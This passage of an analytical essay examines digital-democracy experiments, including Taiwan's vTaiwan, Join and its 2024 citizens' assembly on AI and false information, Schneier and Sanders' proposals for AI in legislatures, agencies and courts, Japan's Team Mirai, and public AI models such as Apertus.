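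The result was vTaiwan, a consultation process that g0v volunteers built and ran. It has four stages. In the proposal stage, officials and volunteers define the problem. This took between a few weeks and a year, according to Noveck in *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* In the opinion stage, anyone can write statements and vote on Polis. In the reflection stage, the interested parties discuss the results face to face. In the legislation stage, the government turns what they agreed on into a bill or regulation.

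### Uber and online alcohol sales

vTaiwan first used Polis in August 2015, on the question of how to regulate Uber. Within days, the votes formed two opinion groups, one for Uber and one, about twice as large, against it. Participants then began writing statements that might win over the other side, mostly about safety and insurance. MIT Technology Review's *The simple but ingenious system Taiwan uses to crowdsource its laws* (2018) reports that seven statements ended with almost universal approval. One asked for "a fair regulatory regime", another wanted private passenger vehicles registered, and a third would let a driver work for several fleets and platforms at once.

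The stakeholder meeting, transcribed on archive.tw, showed how much these statements left unresolved. Officials responsible for transport, tax and commerce attended, along with Uber managers, taxi companies and academics, while almost a hundred people watched online. Tang presented six joint recommendations and said that some contradicted each other. The transport ministry argued that Uber set the prices and dispatched the drivers, so it was running a taxi business without a licence in a city that already had too many taxis. Uber replied that its drivers were sharing cars that would otherwise sit idle, and pointed out that 80 to 90 per cent of participants wanted new rules. The taxi companies wanted new rules too, but ones that would let them vary their fares as Uber did.

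Insurance was supposedly a point of agreement. Uber promised NT$20 million of cover, but when a participant at the meeting asked which company provided it, Uber's representatives couldn't name the insurer or show the policy. The questioner complained of being treated like an idiot. Uber's side then agreed to send the policy to Tsai's office, a commitment nobody could have obtained by voting on Polis.

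MIT Technology Review reports that the government adopted regulations along the lines vTaiwan had produced. The regulations did not settle the dispute. Uber kept running its unlicensed service until February 2017, when it suspended operations after the legislature raised the maximum fine to NT$25 million. It returned two months later with licensed rental-car companies as partners, and in 2019 the transport ministry changed the rules again to stop rental cars from working as taxis.

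The second well-known case concerned online alcohol sales. Around 2011, the finance ministry decided to legalise them, but merchants had argued for years, without result, with groups that worried about children buying alcohol. In March 2016, about 450 people discussed the question on vTaiwan. Within weeks, they recommended that only a few platforms should sell alcohol, and that buyers should pay by credit card and collect their purchases at convenience stores, where staff could check their age. By late April, the government had sent parliament a draft bill containing these ideas. Then Tsai Ing-wen's new government took office and withdrew all pending bills, including this one, which never became law.

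### What the 80 per cent counts

The alcohol case affects how to read the most quoted figure about vTaiwan. In August 2018, vTaiwan's website listed 26 cases and said that 80 per cent had led to "decisive government action". Plurality says that 80 per cent of 28 issues "led to legislative action". Noveck credits vTaiwan's participants with helping to craft "26 pieces of national legislation", which counts all 26 cases as laws.

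These are three different claims about nearly the same set of cases. Sending parliament a draft is a government action, and arguably a legislative one, even if parliament never votes on it. MIT Technology Review lists the alcohol rules among vTaiwan's results, so the 80 per cent may well include them. *Plurality* doesn't define "legislative action", so the safest reading is that about 22 consultations led to some official step. At least one produced a statute, which lets financial technology companies run small trials outside the normal rules.

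Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, later said that it "hasn't been used for any major decisions since 2018" and that legislators "don't take it seriously". Hsu was in the opposition and had a motive to criticise the government, but the figures support his complaint. The number of issues vTaiwan had considered rose only from 26 in 2018 to 28 when *Plurality* was published in 2024, and participants numbered about 200,000 in both years. Karen Yu, a legislator from the ruling party, had said in 2018 that vTaiwan had at times come "close to death".

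*Plurality* attributes the decline to the pandemic, which stopped face-to-face meetings, and to the heavy demands on volunteers, the narrow range of topics and the government's lack of any duty to respond. The decline was already under way two years before the pandemic, so the pandemic can't fully explain it.

Sources disagree about that duty. The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* says that staff from the relevant agencies had to take part and that a government unit, the Public Digital Innovation Space, ran the process. MIT Technology Review and *Plurality* describe a volunteer project whose results the government could ignore. The Computational Democracy Project is probably describing a later system inside government. Tang founded the government unit in 2016, after the Uber consultation, and then helped to build a network of civil servants trained to work with the public, called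 Participation Officers. Even for this later system, the Computational Democracy Project says only that staff had to take part, not that the government had to adopt the results.

A 2018 bill would have required the government to "support" open deliberation on the digital economy, but it didn't define "support". Six years later, *Plurality* still listed the lack of a mandate among vTaiwan's problems.

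The process depended on who was in office. Tang says projects run by a minister without a department often fade when a new minister arrives, because the role is personal and has no budget. To prevent this, Tang put such work into multi-year infrastructure budgets, which successors must carry out once parliament approves them.

### Join and the duty to respond

On Join, the government's own platform, a participating agency does have to respond when a petition gets more than 5,000 signatures. It must answer point by point and explain why it accepts or rejects each proposal. Join also covers a broader range of topics than vTaiwan, including when high schools should start the day and whether a marine park should ban fishing. Tang says that the first citizens' petition on Join sped up health insurance coverage for an expensive cancer drug.

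Join sometimes also uses Polis. More than 10,000 people voted on a proposal to cane drunk drivers, sex offenders and child abusers. At first, one group supported caning, another opposed it, and a third wanted something harsher. The statements that eventually won broad agreement were about preventing the crimes, which a yes-or-no petition would not have shown. By August 2018, the proposals being considered for legislation included alcohol locks and confiscating drunk drivers' cars.

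For about three years before the pandemic, Participation Officers also held deliberations on two cases a month, one they chose from the petitions and one that ministers nominated. *Plurality* says that roughly half the population has used Join, though its 11,000 daily visitors are only about one person in 2,000. Some recent petitions, including one about an inspection fee for Bluetooth devices, have drawn hundreds of thousands of signatures. However, agencies are only required to give reasons, and they can do that by explaining why they will do nothing.

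Tang argues that broad listening needs only a promise to respond. In a short reply on archive.tw, Tang gives the example of Bowling Green, Kentucky, which held the 2018 Polis conversation. When the town consulted residents again in 2025, this time about its future in 2050, local developers, museum curators and others promised in advance to answer the results point by point and to act on whatever residents agreed on.

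This is a weak test of Tang's claim because there was no similar town without such a promise to compare it with, and because a developer can commit to a building but not to a change in the law. Taiwan's record suggests that a promise is neither necessary nor sufficient. The Uber consultation influenced regulations although nobody had a legal duty to respond, because a minister had convened it and wanted a result. The government answered the alcohol consultation within weeks, but the bill died when the government changed. A promise probably matters most to participants, who have more reason to spend an evening on Polis if they know somebody will have to reply.

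### The 2024 assembly on AI and false information

By 2024, scammers were using deepfakes, AI-generated imitations of real people, to make celebrities appear to endorse fake investments. On 23 March 2024, the Ministry of Digital Affairs, then under Tang, held an online citizens' assembly on how large platforms should use AI against false information. Organisers texted 200,000 random mobile numbers and got 1,760 valid replies, from which they chose people to match the population by age, gender and region. They also recruited some digital professionals directly. The assembly had 447 participants, in 44 groups of about ten. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Liu, 2024) reports that 436 of them completed the surveys before and after.

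Tang overstated how representative the participants were in calling them "statistically the same as the wider polity". Fewer than 1 per cent of the people contacted replied, and according to the Taiwanese Ministry of Digital Affairs' *「Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity」Citizens’ Deliberative Assembly*, 88 per cent of participants had been to college. About 93 per cent needed a computer or the internet for work, compared with 54 per cent of Taiwan's workforce. The organisers weighted the results by age, gender and region, which doesn't correct for education.

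The participants read briefing material, argued among themselves and questioned eight experts. AI had a modest role. Stanford University's discussion platform timed the speakers, managed the queue, encouraged quiet participants and produced live transcripts. Tang compares it to a "glorified chess clock". AI also helped produce a same-day summary of all the discussions, a job that usually takes days.

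The organisers wrote the policy options in advance. The table shows the percentage of participants who supported some of them. The earlier figures were calculated from the changes the ministry reported.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms should bear primary responsibility for information integrity | 88.5 | 85.3 |
| The government should bear primary responsibility for it | 87.2 | 86.2 |
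| The government should heavily fine platforms whose misuse of AI does harm | 89.9 | 85.5 |
| Platforms should make users label AI-generated content | 92.2 | 89.7 |
| Platforms should disclose the algorithms they use to analyse content | 83.1 | 55.6 |

Most of these proposals were very popular before anyone had discussed them, so the assembly mostly confirmed an existing consensus. At least 71 per cent must have agreed with both of the first two statements, although platforms and government can't both bear primary responsibility. The last row is the best argument for holding an assembly, because an ordinary poll would have found overwhelming support for disclosing algorithms, but that support fell by a third after a single afternoon of discussion. Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, introduces an interview with Tang by noting that polls give only broad indications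 of how people would judge particular proposals.

### Did the assembly change the law?

The cabinet approved a package of anti-fraud measures on 9 May 2024, less than seven weeks after the assembly. The package would require large platforms to remove fraudulent advertisements, verify and disclose who paid for advertisements, and appoint a legal representative in Taiwan (ECCT 2024, *Cabinet proposes stricter anti-fraud measures*). The legislature passed the fraud law on 12 July (Chung 2024, *Legislature passes fraud prevention bill third reading*). Platforms that leave a scam advertisement up for more than 24 hours after the government notifies them can face fines of up to NT$25 million (Shan 2024, *Ministry unveils online fraud enforcement rules*).

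In *5 questions for Audrey Tang* (2024), Tang says that the law "ratifies the common understandings" of the assembly, citing as an example the requirement for digital signatures on advertisements that might impersonate celebrities. In its report, the ministry says only that the results align with the cabinet's draft. The closest match is a rule that advertisements must disclose deepfaked images of people, since participants wanted AI-generated content labelled. But the survey results in that report include no question about checking advertisers' identities. When Tang presented the assembly's conclusions to Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in April, digital signatures came up as one way for platforms to show that content was genuine. The ministry's transcript, *Meeting with international AI companies on information integrity alignment assembly*, records no demand that advertisers prove who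 they are.

The government was also working on identity checks before the assembly met. In *黃仁勳教你存股?*, an interview with the Taiwan FactCheck Center, the interior minister described a 2023 package of laws that required real names on online investment advertisements. The government had strong reasons to go further, because telephone and online fraud cases passed 20,000 that year, a record according to the Control Yuan's *政府防制電信網路詐欺之對策與檢討*.

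The assembly may still have helped. Trust in the ministry rose by nine points among participants, and Tang could tell the companies that a cross-section of the public wanted them to act. But showing that the assembly changed the law would require a draft from before 23 March and a clause that the government later added or altered because of what participants said. Neither Tang's account nor the ministry's report includes this evidence.

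### Taiwan's national record

The strongest part of the national record that *Plurality* cites is Taiwan's response to Covid-19. The disease killed only 12 people there up to April 2021, without a lockdown, and in 2020 the economy grew faster than that of any other rich country except Ireland. The chapter doesn't trace the causes, but it names several that have little to do with digital democracy. Taiwan is an island, it restricted travel early, its vice-president was an epidemiologist, and its experience with SARS had prepared people to wear masks.

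Technology did contribute, as when volunteers used open government data to map which shops had masks in stock. Tang says they built the map in three days because they could reuse software from earlier maps of air and water quality. This is evidence for open data and skilled volunteers, but it has little bearing on whether consultation improves policy. By Tang's account, the government's epidemic command centre set the goals and civic technologists worked on meeting them fairly. Participation Officers spent more time countering rumours than running deliberations.

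The cut-off date also makes Taiwan's record look better. *Plurality* ends the "crisis" in April 2021 because vaccines were then widely available in the United States, but Taiwan's first large outbreak began the next month. *Plurality* acknowledges that Taiwan did much worse from mid-2021, when many people died because of problems with producing and distributing vaccines. It suggests that crises create a civic unity that later fades. A simpler explanation is that border controls worked until the virus got in, after which Taiwan needed vaccines it didn't have. The digital institutions were in place throughout, so they can't by themselves explain why the results changed.

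The evidence on polarisation has a similar problem. *Plurality* cites research that puts Taiwan among the five countries where supporters of rival parties dislike each other least. It also mentions studies that found political polarisation rising slightly since the Sunflower Movement, the period when Taiwan built these tools. Polarisation might have risen more without them, but vTaiwan reached only about 1 per cent of the population, which is very few people to shift a national average. The threat from China is another possible explanation for the low hostility between rival parties' supporters. *Plurality* cites a study that found foreign manipulation tends to unite Taiwanese people against it.

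Consultation was next tested in a dispute between the parties. Tang says consultation is most useful when a problem is urgent and nobody is sure which authority should handle it. The dispute behind the 2024 Bluebird movement fits that description, since protesters gathered outside the legislature over how to divide power between parliament and the executive. vTaiwan ran a Polis conversation early in the dispute. A year later, campaigners tried to remove 31 opposition legislators through recall votes, and every attempt failed. Tang blames "certain radical elements" for taking over the conversation in the month before the main vote in July 2025, and says people have begun to reconcile since.

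*Plurality*'s figures on polarisation all predate the recall campaign. In an October 2026 interview with CommonWealth Magazine (*Harvard's Steven Levitsky*, 2026), the political scientist Steven Levitsky said that democracy in Taiwan now outperforms America's, but warned that partisan fights over the rules could leave it unable to function.

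## How Schneier and Sanders would put AI to work in parties and government

Taiwan's consultations worked best when a minister wanted a result, and they faded when that minister left. Schneier and Sanders expect AI in politics to depend on powerful people in the same way. In *Rewiring Democracy* (2025), they attribute the power AI gives its users to its speed, scale, scope and sophistication. It decides faster, does more tasks at once, handles more kinds of task, and weighs more factors than a person can.

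In an interview with Jacobsen, also titled *Rewiring Democracy*, Sanders contrasts two uses of AI. Colleagues in Massachusetts use it to help groups agree on policy proposals, while the ruler of Dubai has promised to use it for a "comprehensive legislative plan". Sanders can't use ChatGPT to dictate a country's laws, however good the next version is. What AI does for people depends on the power they already have, and on the courts, elections and rules that limit that power.

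Tang and Weyl hope that public investment can redirect the technology itself. Schneier told Jacobsen that "we cannot steer how technology works", because that is a matter of science and engineering, but that people can steer how they use it. Their positions are closer than this suggests, since Schneier and Sanders also want governments to build AI models. But most of Schneier and Sanders's proposals use tools that anyone can already buy, so people can now examine who has gained power in a parliament or an agency.

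### Writing laws

A legislator without the staff to write a detailed bill can leave the details to the executive or take text from lobbyists. Sanders and Schneier (2025), in *AI Will Write Complex Laws*, cite research on US states which found that legislatures with fewer resources borrowed the most text from lobbyists and other states. A language model can help the legislator draft detailed rules on subjects as different as crop machinery and street lighting. It can also find inconsistencies in a long bill, such as a list of disasters that appears six times but is missing one disaster the last time. When the legislature writes details into the statute, the executive loses discretion over them.

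Sanders and Schneier expect American legislators to want AI's help in writing detailed laws. In a study of federal laws enacted between 1993 and 2014, researchers found that major laws passed under divided government were 65 per cent more complex than similar ones passed when one party controlled Congress and the presidency. Congress also has more reason to be specific since June 2024, when the Supreme Court overturned the Chevron doctrine, under which courts deferred to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

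So far, AI has helped legislators write, but there is little sign that it has moved power away from executives. In 2023, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT write a bill on water infrastructure, and the other councillors passed it without knowing that AI had written it. Schneier and Sanders (2025) report in *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* that 20 per cent of staff in US state legislatures said they were using AI by the end of 2024, and another 40 per cent were considering it.

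In his review of *Rewiring Democracy*, Robert Diab doubts that AI will change lawmaking as much as the book suggests. Legislators often leave a clause vague because they can't agree on clearer wording, and a drafting tool doesn't remove the disagreement. Sanders and Schneier concede that Congress has political reasons to let agencies make the hard decisions.

Lobbyists can use the same tools to write loopholes, and party leaders can use them to supply their members with finished bills. Transformer's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* reports that no regulations limit the use of AI in writing laws. More detailed laws may also give lawyers more to exploit. In November 2026, Schneier publicised the work of researchers who had used language models to find many apparently unrecorded loopholes in German law.

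### Agencies, courts and citizens

In government agencies, AI lets officials apply a rule to far more cases than they could read themselves. A tax office could check large amounts of data for fraud. Whether it does depends on its instructions, so the publisher of Schneier and Sanders' book describes automating "either the enforcement or neglect" of regulation. In *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, an interview with Big Think, Schneier points out that the US tax authority lacks staff because Congress chose to underfund it, and software can't reverse that choice.

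American health insurance shows how much the instructions given to AI matter. Private insurers that run Medicare plans, which mainly cover older people, already use algorithms to approve or refuse treatment. In December 2025, Schneier and Sanders described a new federal programme that pays vendors for using AI to reject requests for care that it considers wasteful. The government could instead pay vendors to use similar software to approve necessary care faster.

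Sanders would set deadlines for routine decisions on benefits and let each agency choose between buying software and hiring people. He says tens of thousands of Americans die every year while waiting for disability payments. But a fast system can repeat one mistake on a huge scale, as in Australia's "Robodebt" scandal, when the government wrongly told hundreds of thousands of people to repay benefits. Schneier and Sanders reply that AI should be compared with existing bureaucracies, which are often biased and opaque too, and they want strong rights of appeal.

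Judges have started using AI without waiting for new rules. In 2024, the US federal judge Kevin Newsom consulted it for a second opinion on the plain meaning of words in a law. AI gives judges quick research help, but they may have no duty to tell the parties they used it. Schneier and Sanders accept such independent use. They worry more about one company's product spreading through the whole judiciary, which would give that company influence over a great many rulings. When AI contributes to a judgment, they want courts to disclose it, explain the criteria, get the parties' consent and allow review by a human. Diab questions whether that would be enough, since people accept a verdict partly because a person has made a moral judgement about the case.

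AI can make politics easier for citizens to follow. Massachusetts legislators file about 8,000 bills a year, and Sanders works on a project that uses AI to explain what each bill does and where it stands. This mostly helps people without a professional lobbyist. The book also describes hypothetical AI proxies that would guess a person's views from past behaviour and vote for them. Eubanks (2025), in *AI Has a Democracy Problem*, objects that people form their preferences by taking part in politics, so a proxy would skip the process that might have changed their minds. She traces the mistake to the book's description of democracy as an "information system" that turns preferences into policy. Her objection is strong against voting proxies but much weaker against a tool that explains a bill, which may help people take part.

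### Team Mirai's rise

Schneier and Sanders' fullest example of AI in party politics is Japan's Team Mirai ("Team Future"). Its founder, the software engineer Takahiro Anno, ran for governor of Tokyo in July 2024 as a 33-year-old independent. In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) report that an AI avatar trained on his manifesto answered 8,600 questions during a 17-day livestream. Anno came fifth of 56 candidates, with more than 150,000 votes, or 2.3 per cent.

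Anno founded Team Mirai in May 2025 and won a seat in the upper house that July. The party aimed for five seats in the lower-house election of 8 February 2026. It won 11 of 465, with 3.97 million votes, or 6.9 per cent of the total, according to Asia Times.

Anno credits Tang's work as an inspiration. But after a visit to Taiwan, his team concluded that use of Join had shrunk after Tang left government and that the platform had lost its engineering support. He therefore wants tools that run automatically and don't need a charismatic leader, although he is still the lead engineer on some of them.

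One of these tools, the AI interviewer, can ask follow-up questions, which Polis can't. The party chooses a topic and posts a link on social media. The interviewer starts with a broad question, asks for reasons, and then tests the answer against particular cases. In October 2025, it interviewed someone for forty minutes who supported a bill to shrink the Diet, Japan's parliament. It asked what they would think of cutting only seats filled by proportional representation. The person cared little about such details and supported the bill because they wanted politicians to show that they could reform themselves, a reason an ordinary poll would have missed.

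By 7 December 2025, the party had logged more than 8,200 interviews totaling about 5,000 hours. For the bill on the Diet's size, AI condensed more than 36,000 messages into thirteen findings. The summary cites individual interviews, which the party publishes anonymously, so readers can check it for the kind of error that Claude made in Bowling Green.

### Did listening change policy or win votes?

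There is some evidence that suggestions changed the manifesto. In 2024, Anno posted it on GitHub, a site where programmers propose changes to each other's code. One user suggested public funding to vaccinate pregnant women against RSV, a respiratory virus, and Anno adopted the idea within a day. Japan later made this national policy, but Schneier and Sanders give no evidence that his manifesto influenced the government.

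The team then built Idobata, a chatbot that turns a conversation into a proposed edit, so that people didn't need to understand GitHub. The party received about 9,700 suggestions for its 2025 manifesto and accepted 348. The chatbot filed 98 per cent of the suggestions, but the party accepted only 190 of these, or about 2 per cent. It accepted well over half of the roughly 200 that people filed directly, though some of those may have been small technical corrections, as in 2024. Even so, the chatbot gave influence to only a small share of the people it brought in. Anno decides what goes into the manifesto, so participants have no more binding power than vTaiwan's did.

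Before the 2026 election, voters sent Team Mirai more than 38,000 questions and over 6,000 suggestions. The biggest issue was the consumption tax, which the major parties promised to cut. According to *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It*, the party reviewed dozens of public suggestions and kept its position against a cut. It instead offered lower social insurance contributions and a tax credit for families with children. A party can listen carefully and still reject a popular idea, but this decision is not evidence that public input changed Team Mirai's policy.

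That position probably won more votes than the software did. The Star's *The AI Evangelists on a mission to shake up Japan* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report, says analysts consider it a critical reason for the party's success. Blavatnik School of Government's *A confidence vote that reshaped Japanese politics* also links the gains to the party's lone stand against the tax cuts. A party with no AI could have taken the same stand. The consultation was also small compared with the vote, since even if every suggestion came from a different Team Mirai voter, only about one in 640 of the party's voters made one. The tools may still have helped by attracting news coverage and making the party look competent, but nobody has measured that.

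It is also unclear who took part. Anno accepts that the users are self-selected and says he uses the tools to find a range of views, not to count votes. *Japan's Team Mirai Uses Tech to Bolster Democracy, Not Undermine It* associates the party with young, urban voters, but the exit polls in the New York Times report show that it did particularly well among urban people in their 40s and 50s. It won 11.4 per cent of voters with no party loyalty, compared with 25 per cent for the ruling Liberal Democratic Party (LDP), according to Jiji Press' *25 Pct of Nonpartisan Voters Back LDP in Proportional Representation* (2026). Among people who relied on social media and video sites to choose a party, its share was 7.7 per cent, close to its national result, according to Jiji Press' *43 Pct Used Social Media, Video Sites for Voting Decisions* (2026).

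### Team Mirai in parliament

Since the election, Team Mirai has worked with parties on the left and right. Jiji Press' *Team Mirai Faces Challenge of How to Confront Takaichi Govt* (2026) reports that the party submitted two joint bills, one with the Communists and another opposition party on the cost of expensive medical treatment, and one with the right-wing Sanseito to ban corporate donations. Team Mirai also joined an opposition boycott of the Diet.

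Team Mirai's votes matter most in the upper house, where the government has no majority. In July 2026, the party agreed to support a government-backed bill to create a secondary capital in return for a provision on information technology. News On Japan's *Japan Enacts Law to Create Backup Capital in Major Disasters* reports that the bill passed by 123 votes to 121. If Anno alone had voted the other way, the result would have been a tie. Many opposition parties said the bill favoured Osaka, and one opposition lawmaker complained that Team Mirai was playing into the coalition's hands. Jiji Press' account of the deal describes bargaining between parties and mentions no public consultation.

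The party has not stopped the tax cut so far. On 6 November 2026, the lower house passed a bill to reduce the tax on food from 8 to 1 per cent for two years, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling bloc pushes tax cut bill through lower house amid criticism* (2026). The coalition holds about three-quarters of the seats there, so Team Mirai's 11 members could not have blocked it.

The party's software may spread further than its policies. The party used its public funding to hire engineers, and it gives its code away. The LDP has agreed to use two of the party's tools, one that explains bills and one that shows how parties spend money. If it does, Japanese voters will find it easier to follow parliament, whichever party they support. But these tools don't give citizens a say in what the LDP does.

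### Four tasks and a public alternative

Schneier and Sanders propose a programme in four parts, which they summarise in *Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?*:

- **Resist** harmful uses, such as facial recognition that automates surveillance.
- **Use AI responsibly** in government where it improves results, for example in translation and faster decisions.
- **Reform** the AI industry through transparency, public oversight and limits on exploiting people's data.
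- **Renovate** democratic institutions that AI could disrupt, such as advertising rules written before deepfakes.

Schneier considers renovation most urgent and says most of the changes needed won't be specific to AI. He and Sanders would restrict what people and companies do with AI rather than the size of models, because size limits soon go out of date.

The main proposal for reforming the industry is public AI, meaning models that public institutions build under democratic control. In *How to build AI for democracy*, Schneier and Sanders argue that voters can replace a government, whereas a company must serve its shareholders. They also think a democracy shouldn't make civic decisions with secret, privately owned software. Competition from public models would push companies to match them on price, access and openness.

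Schneier told the Harvard Gazette, in *What if we used AI to strengthen democracy?*, that this was still theoretical when they wrote the book. In September 2025, researchers at Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a language model with open code and data. They trained it on a hydropowered public supercomputer and removed more than 2.5 million documents whose owners had opted out of AI training. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in a later part of *Rewiring Democracy Now*, put the computing cost at $36 million to $100 million. The lower figure covers only the final training run. At the same hourly rates, all the computing would cost $60 million to $100 million, not including the salaries of about 20 main researchers.

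That is affordable for a small rich country, but the model is weak. Apertus scored 69.6 per cent on a standard test of knowledge, while GPT-5, then a leading commercial model, scored above 92. Sanders and Schneier compare it to GPT-3.5, which powered the first ChatGPT in 2022. Apertus may be good enough for many routine tasks, but companies have little reason to fear competition from it. Singapore's experience also shows how hard it is to stay independent. Its public project first trained small models from scratch but later mostly adapted models from Google and Alibaba.

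Apertus has users outside Switzerland. EPFL's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI's new chatbot* describes an experimental chatbot from Current AI, a partnership that is raising $2.5 billion over five years for public AI.

Public ownership of Apertus has not yet given citizens much control over it. The Apertus team wrote the model's guiding principles and then surveyed about 140 Swiss residents, who on average agreed with them 97 per cent of the time. By design, the project is largely independent of elected politicians. Sanders and Schneier acknowledge that citizens have less oversight of it than they might expect to have over a public water or electricity company.

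### Who can limit companies and presidents?

The biggest threat to the programme is that AI gives the most help to those who already have the most power. Schneier and Sanders write that AI "especially benefits those with the most resources". Diab finds it hard to reconcile the book's expectation that AI will spread from the bottom up with an industry in which a few firms control the strongest systems. Another review, *Algorithmic Optimism, Democratic Reality* (2025), criticises the book for cataloguing AI products without checking how well they work, and for proposing remedies too weak for the companies it describes.

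In December 2026, Schneier and Sanders published a more specific plan. They propose taxing the energy that large data centres use and stopping any company from controlling chips, computing infrastructure and models together. They would also make companies liable for harm and give workers at least 40 per cent of the board seats at the largest corporations. In an earlier essay (Schneier, 2026), they argue against Senator Bernie Sanders' plan for the government to take half the stock of AI companies. They argue that a government that profits from the companies' growth would have a reason to protect them, much as Norway's dependence on oil companies has held back its climate policy.

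These measures address corporate power better than executive power. In *AI Is a Power Amplifier*, Nathan Sanders explains that a president's orders normally pass through many layers of officials, which slows a leader with authoritarian impulses. If software makes the decisions, a few people at the top can change them everywhere at once. He cites DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, whose staff wanted an "AI-first" approach to decisions.

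This weakens Schneier and Sanders's hope for legislatures. Congress might use AI to write tighter laws while the president uses it to bypass the officials who carry them out. The president also doesn't need to assemble a majority first. Public AI could make the problem worse by giving the government another system to control. Schneier and Sanders admit that people may not trust their own government with it, but reply that elections at least offer a remedy. Keeping politicians away from the model, as the Swiss do, reduces the danger but also reduces democratic control.

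Schneier and Sanders argue that Democrats would gain more from trying and failing to pass the plan than from giving up. If President Trump vetoes the bills, they want Democrats to find enough Republicans to reach the two-thirds majority in both houses of Congress needed to override him.
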